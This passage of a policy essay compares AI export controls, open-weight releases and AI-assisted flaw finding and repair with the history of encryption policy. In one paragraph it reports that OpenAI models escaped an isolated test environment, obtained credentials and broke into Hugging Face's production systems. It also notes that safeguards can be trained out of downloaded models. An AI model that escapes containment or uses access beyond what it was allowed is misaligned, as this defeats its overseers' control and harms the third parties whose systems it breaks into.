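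The document that removed the old rule also introduced new controls on chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

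Anyone who exports or transfers such chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting work among sites. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Citing the risk that chips would be diverted, the department also began requiring licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for some American-owned buyers.

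The chip rule avoids some of the problems with the June order. The licence applies to a physical product, so the government does not have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export. Companies can also read the threshold in advance and send comments until 19 January 2027.

If the rule makes computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, it could lengthen the open-weight lag, but it is too new to show any effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so this does not prove they failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) nevertheless warned against relying on chip controls alone, citing weak enforcement, a growing grey market and developers' ability to adapt.

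The US government has also considered restricting open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that it might limit access to Chinese ones, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies issued a joint statement arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to policymakers that week. A ban could keep American companies from offering Chinese models to their customers, but it could not erase copies people had already downloaded.

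The same limit applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office, says the bill would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. Anthropic demonstrated that ability in June. A company that publishes its models' weights could shut down only the copies on its own computers.

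## Whether defensive AI favours defenders as encryption does

If a restriction on an AI model lasts only a few months, its value depends on what attackers and defenders would have done with the model in that time. Encryption clearly favoured defenders. A longer key adds almost no work for its user but multiplies the attacker's work, and one person's cipher does not help anyone break another's. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, attacker or defender, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and people install it.

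Even encryption depends on this slower work. In 2026 Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reported that the model also wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers had to repair the flaw, which a longer key would not have fixed, and every device that uses the library needs the new version.

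More powerful tools may eventually favour defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes a 2019 argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches thoroughly enough can find them all.

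Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If the chance is 10 percent, the attacker finds ten. The defender has probably found one of those, which leaves nine to exploit. At 50 percent the attacker has 25 usable flaws, at 90 percent nine, and at 99 percent one. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

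Real programs do change. Developers add features that bring new flaws, and repairs sometimes introduce flaws too. The example also assumes that the defender repairs each flaw as soon as it finds it, which is often far from true.

### A head start with made-up numbers

A second example, also with invented figures, shows how much depends on repairs. A new model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equivalent model in six months. Under vetted access, approved defenders repair 60 of the flaws in that time. Under immediate release, everyone gets the model at once, including attackers, and the larger group of defenders repairs 80. Repairs arrive at a steady pace. Seventy percent of computers install each one immediately, and the rest never do.

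Under vetted access, repairs close 60 × 0.7 = 42 flaws on the average computer, which leaves 58 open when the attackers' model arrives. Under immediate release, they close 80 × 0.7 = 56 and leave 44. The table shows how many flaws remain open on the average computer after six months under these and two other sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Vetted access | Immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 | 44 |
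| Everyone repairs flaws a third as fast | 86 | 81 |
| Two-thirds of the approved defenders left out | 86 | 44 |

Immediate release leaves fewer flaws open at the end in every row, but by then attackers have had the model for six months. During that time, on the original assumptions, the average computer had 72 open flaws that attackers could use the model to look for, while vetted access would have kept the model from them. The defenders' head start is therefore worth having, even with most of the approved defenders left out. If repairs are slow, though, it mostly postpones the attacks, because 86 of the 100 flaws are still open at the end.

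The result reverses if some attackers secretly have an equivalent model from the beginning. Over the six months, the average computer has 79 open flaws under vetted access and 72 under immediate release. If two-thirds of the approved defenders are left out, the figure under vetted access rises to 93. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which suggests that most attackers would have to wait for an equivalent model, but a foreign intelligence service might not.

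Vetted access can also help attackers, because once a developer publishes a repair, they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In the example, 30 percent of computers never install the repair, so after six months attackers without the new model could know about 18 flaws that were still open on the average computer. This comparison used to take more skill. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who asked GPT-4 to analyse the repair for a flaw in remote-login software and write an attack on systems that lacked it. Murphy and Stone also report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public description of each flaw and the project's record of changes.

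### How quickly AI can repair software

The best test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency, DARPA. In the final, seven teams' systems searched, without human help, real software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 repairs for those. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent.

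DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a bug report was correct. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired, ignoring everything else the money bought.

Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. A general-purpose coding agent, given a working attack for each flaw, correctly repaired 33. Team Atlanta's winning system scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up, mostly because it kept running after its closest rivals had stopped.

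The analysts also had people read the coding agent's repairs, because a repair can pass every automated test and still be wrong. The agent's work cost about $120, but checking its repairs and those of a second agent took two weeks of one person's time. The competition didn't involve overworked maintainers deciding whether to accept a repair or users having to install it.

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2025 Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding unknown flaws, identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database engine. Only attackers knew about the flaw, and SQLite's developers repaired it before anyone exploited it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The claim comes from the company that built the agent, and one success does not show how often it could be repeated. But it is a clear case of AI taking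 away an advantage that attackers already had.

Project Glasswing has produced the largest set of figures on repairs. According to a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had told open-source projects about 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew that developers had repaired 97 of them. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs. The share known to be repaired had doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. If defenders in the earlier example had repaired only 12 of the 100 flaws, about 92 would have been open on the average computer when the head start ended.

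That comparison is too pessimistic for companies that fix their own code. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Many of the reports counted in November were probably recent, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that developers didn't announce.

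The dashboard's totals also leave out flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. By May the model had flagged 6,202 possible high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. Reviewers had checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,587 as real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told developers about roughly 530 serious flaws and knew of 75 repairs. It said repairs took two weeks on average, but that figure may leave out flaws not yet repaired.

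Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought the low number of repairs was "fishy" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is evidence that Mythos is better, since it found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. But the Firefox versions differed, so this was not a controlled test. Schneier also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, which is harder to resolve. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it withholds details to give developers time to write a repair, which is normal industry practice.

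Waiting has its own risk, because other people may find the same flaw. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. By then Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings, and VulnCheck expected more such cases as the rest got older. If developers and other researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers can too.

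### What attackers have gained

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested publicly available models on a realistic simulated attack on a company. In March 2026 it reported that in eighteen months the best models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. None completed all of it, and the models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). A full attempt cost about £65. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

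The National Cyber Security Centre also found that current models generate a lot of noticeable activity and are fairly easy to detect. This helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network.

Models have broken into real systems as well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated. They had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", and blame OpenAI for running them with reduced safeguards and failing to isolate them properly. They are right about who was responsible, but the models were still capable of breaking in.

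Woodward and Rogoyski think that attackers have so far used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, and that it does not yet get them into well-maintained networks. This view fits the hacking campaigns they discuss, including the Chinese state-sponsored one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

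### Organizations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone are most concerned about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. Many have escaped attack because there were too few skilled criminals to attack them all. If AI can do much of a criminal's work, attacking a small manufacturer or a local clinic becomes worthwhile.

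In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. A company can install updates promptly without a written policy, particularly if its software updates itself, so delays are probably less common than the first figure suggests. But delays have done a great deal of damage. In 2017 Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, which still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused losses of more than $4 billion. At Equifax that year, staff updated most of the affected systems within days of a warning but missed an old web application, and attackers got in through it two months later.

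Murphy and Stone concluded in August 2025 that the main obstacle was installing patches, since software makers usually wrote them in time. Google's security researchers, for example, reported that 96.9 percent of the previously unknown flaws they disclosed to developers were fixed within 90 days or an agreed extension. The Glasswing figures suggest that writing patches has since become a serious obstacle too, at least for volunteers who suddenly receive hundreds of reports.

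AI could help these organizations directly by keeping a list of every program they run and telling staff which new flaws affect them. Such a list might have turned up Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, so someone has to set up the tool and pay to keep it running, which the organizations with the most to gain are often the least able to do.

Murphy and Stone predict a surge in attacks but do not measure one. Their argument still weakens the case for giving everyone a flaw-finding model, because a clinic that cannot install today's updates gains nothing from a longer list of flaws. It also weakens the case for giving vetted defenders access first, since the clinic's computers will still be exposed when that head start ends.

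Most people got strong encryption when a company turned it on for them, and automatic updates can spread repairs in a similar way. In the head-start example, if 95 percent of computers installed each repair instead of 70 percent, vetted access would leave 43 flaws open after six months. Immediate release left slightly more open in the original example, despite having 20 more repairs. Some devices would still go without repairs. After researchers announced Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, owners of some industrial equipment waited weeks for a repair from the manufacturer. Others never got one because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

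### Whether public scrutiny improves a model

Cryptographers trust AES partly because rival teams spent years attacking a short, published design, and because its designers could calculate how well it would resist a particular attack. Nobody can check a large AI model this way. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and training set their values, so its developers cannot give a reason for each one. Outsiders who have the weights can still test the model's behaviour thoroughly and study its internal workings.

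When researchers find a way around an open-weight model's safeguards, their discovery doesn't necessarily make the published model safer. The developer can release a better version, but an attacker can keep using the old one. During the AES contest, by contrast, NIST could choose another cipher when cryptographers found weaknesses in one.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not apply to the safeguards built into a downloadable AI model. A published cipher remains secure because its user keeps the key secret, but someone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away.

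Scrutiny is more useful for the ordinary software around a model and for the repairs it produces. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open source, so other programmers can find and fix the bugs that held those systems back. *SoK* reports that one team lost most of its potential points for repairs because of a fault in the code that submitted them. Anyone who reads an open-source repair can also check whether it works, even if the model that wrote it is secret.

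Government institutes and selected companies do some outside testing of closed models, but the public has to trust the testers' results, as it did with Clipper's secret cipher. The technology companies that defended open-weight models in July 2026 similarly objected to relying on a few closed models that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Whether safeguards and logs resemble key escrow

The same companies called those closed models single points of failure, much as critics of key escrow had warned about storing many people's keys in one place. The comparison fits some parts of a provider's system better than others.

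The comparison with key escrow fits a provider's logs well. When a bank's security team asks a model on the provider's servers to examine the bank's software, the provider may receive and keep the source code and a description of any flaw the model finds. Unlike the sender of an end-to-end encrypted message, the bank has to trust the provider to protect this information, as an escrow agent's customers would have to trust the agent.

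Lists of unrepaired flaws are dangerous in the same way. In May 2026 Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be reported to developers. If such information leaks, attackers can use it. The WannaCry attack used a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years, until hackers obtained and published the agency's method of exploiting it. A stolen list of flaws loses value as people install repairs, however, whereas a stolen Clipper unit key could have decrypted recordings from years before.

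A safeguard that refuses dangerous requests is much less like escrow. If it fails, an attacker can use the model to attack other people's systems but does not gain access to other customers' accounts. Escrow also made the product itself less safe. Removing a model's safeguards might make the model more useful to an honest defender, but it would not make the defender's own data safer.

The weights of a closed model are a more serious central target. Someone who stole them could strip out the safeguards and run the model without vetting or logs, and the provider could not withdraw that copy. A provider can also fail by cutting off access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies using Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms all lost them at the same time during the June 2026 shutdown, because the order applied to the developer. If an escrow agent had shut down, the police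 could not have read messages, but its customers could have kept encrypting them.

An open-weight model on the bank's own computers would avoid both the logs and the risk of a shutdown. But the bank would have to accept a weaker model and run it securely, and attackers could download the same model.

### Whether model weights are speech

The court rulings that treated source code as speech depended on people being able to read it, but nobody can learn how to find a flaw in a program by reading a model's weights. Training software calculates the weights, and most people who download them want to run the model.

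A researcher could answer that weights also communicate something. Publishing them lets other scientists repeat an experiment or study how a model represents an idea, which they could not do from a written description. This argument is reasonable for a model released as part of academic research but weaker for one that a company releases mainly as a product, although the files might be identical.

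Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. A licensing law could, for example, limit officials' discretion, set them deadlines and let courts review refusals. That would answer Judge Fletcher's objections to the encryption rules without settling that question. Similar objections apply to the June 2026 order, even though it restricted the use of a service rather than the publication of weights.

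If a court decided that weights were speech, the government could still restrict them in some cases. Under the test in *Junger v. Daley*, it would have to show that the restriction would directly reduce a real harm. That would be hard to show for a model with equivalents available abroad, but easier for one that could do something no published model could.

### Which defensive tools are most like encryption

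"Defensive AI" covers tools that differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. The table starts with those that most resemble encryption.

| Tool | Use to an attacker | Effect of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | Very little | Others can check the proof and reuse the code |
| Repairs | Reveal flaws on computers that lack them | Protects everyone who installs them |
| Detectors | A way to practise avoiding detection | More defenders can use them, but attackers can study them |
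| Flaw-finding models | The same findings that defenders get | Both sides gain, and the speed of repairs decides who gains more |
| Unrestricted weights | The model's full ability, without safeguards or logs | Nobody can recall the copies |

Verified code comes with a mathematical proof that it is free of certain kinds of error. It is the closest parallel to encryption because it stays secure when an attacker can read it, and one person's verified program does not help anyone break into another's. AI could make such proofs easier to write. But a proof covers only what its writers thought to specify. Bernstein, for example, recovered an AES key by timing a server's responses, even though the mathematics of AES was sound. Most of the software people depend on has also already been written, and Murphy and Stone report that AI models are considerably worse at reworking old code than at writing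 new code.

A repair protects the people who install it and gives attackers no new ability against them. Unlike a cipher, it exposes people who delay installing it, so the case for publishing repairs widely is strongest when updates are quick and automatic. A developer may have good reason to delay a repair for a few days so that the makers of several affected products can release it together.

It is harder to say whether detectors, which look for signs of an intrusion, favour defenders. An attacker with a copy can keep adjusting an attack until the detector misses it, much as an offender could practise against a scanner on his own phone. But defenders control their networks and can watch every part of them, and Murphy and Stone expect this to give defenders a decisive advantage eventually. IBM has found that organizations using AI and automation extensively in security save an average of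 more than $2 million per breach, though some of that saving may come from having better security staff.

A model that finds security flaws is more like a codebreaking machine than a cipher, although its owner can also use it to test their own defences. The NSA used its codebreakers' knowledge this way when it helped IBM strengthen DES. How much such a model helps defenders depends on who has it and how quickly they can fix the flaws it finds, so an argument that justifies releasing it one year may not justify it in another.

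Unrestricted weights resemble encryption mainly in that anyone can copy them, use them privately and keep them even if a government or company later decides to withdraw them. This made PGP valuable to people who feared their own governments, and it matters to a hospital or a small country that cannot risk losing access to a model. But a criminal with PGP could only hide his own messages, whereas a criminal with the unrestricted weights of a model like Mythos could search the hospital's software for a way in.
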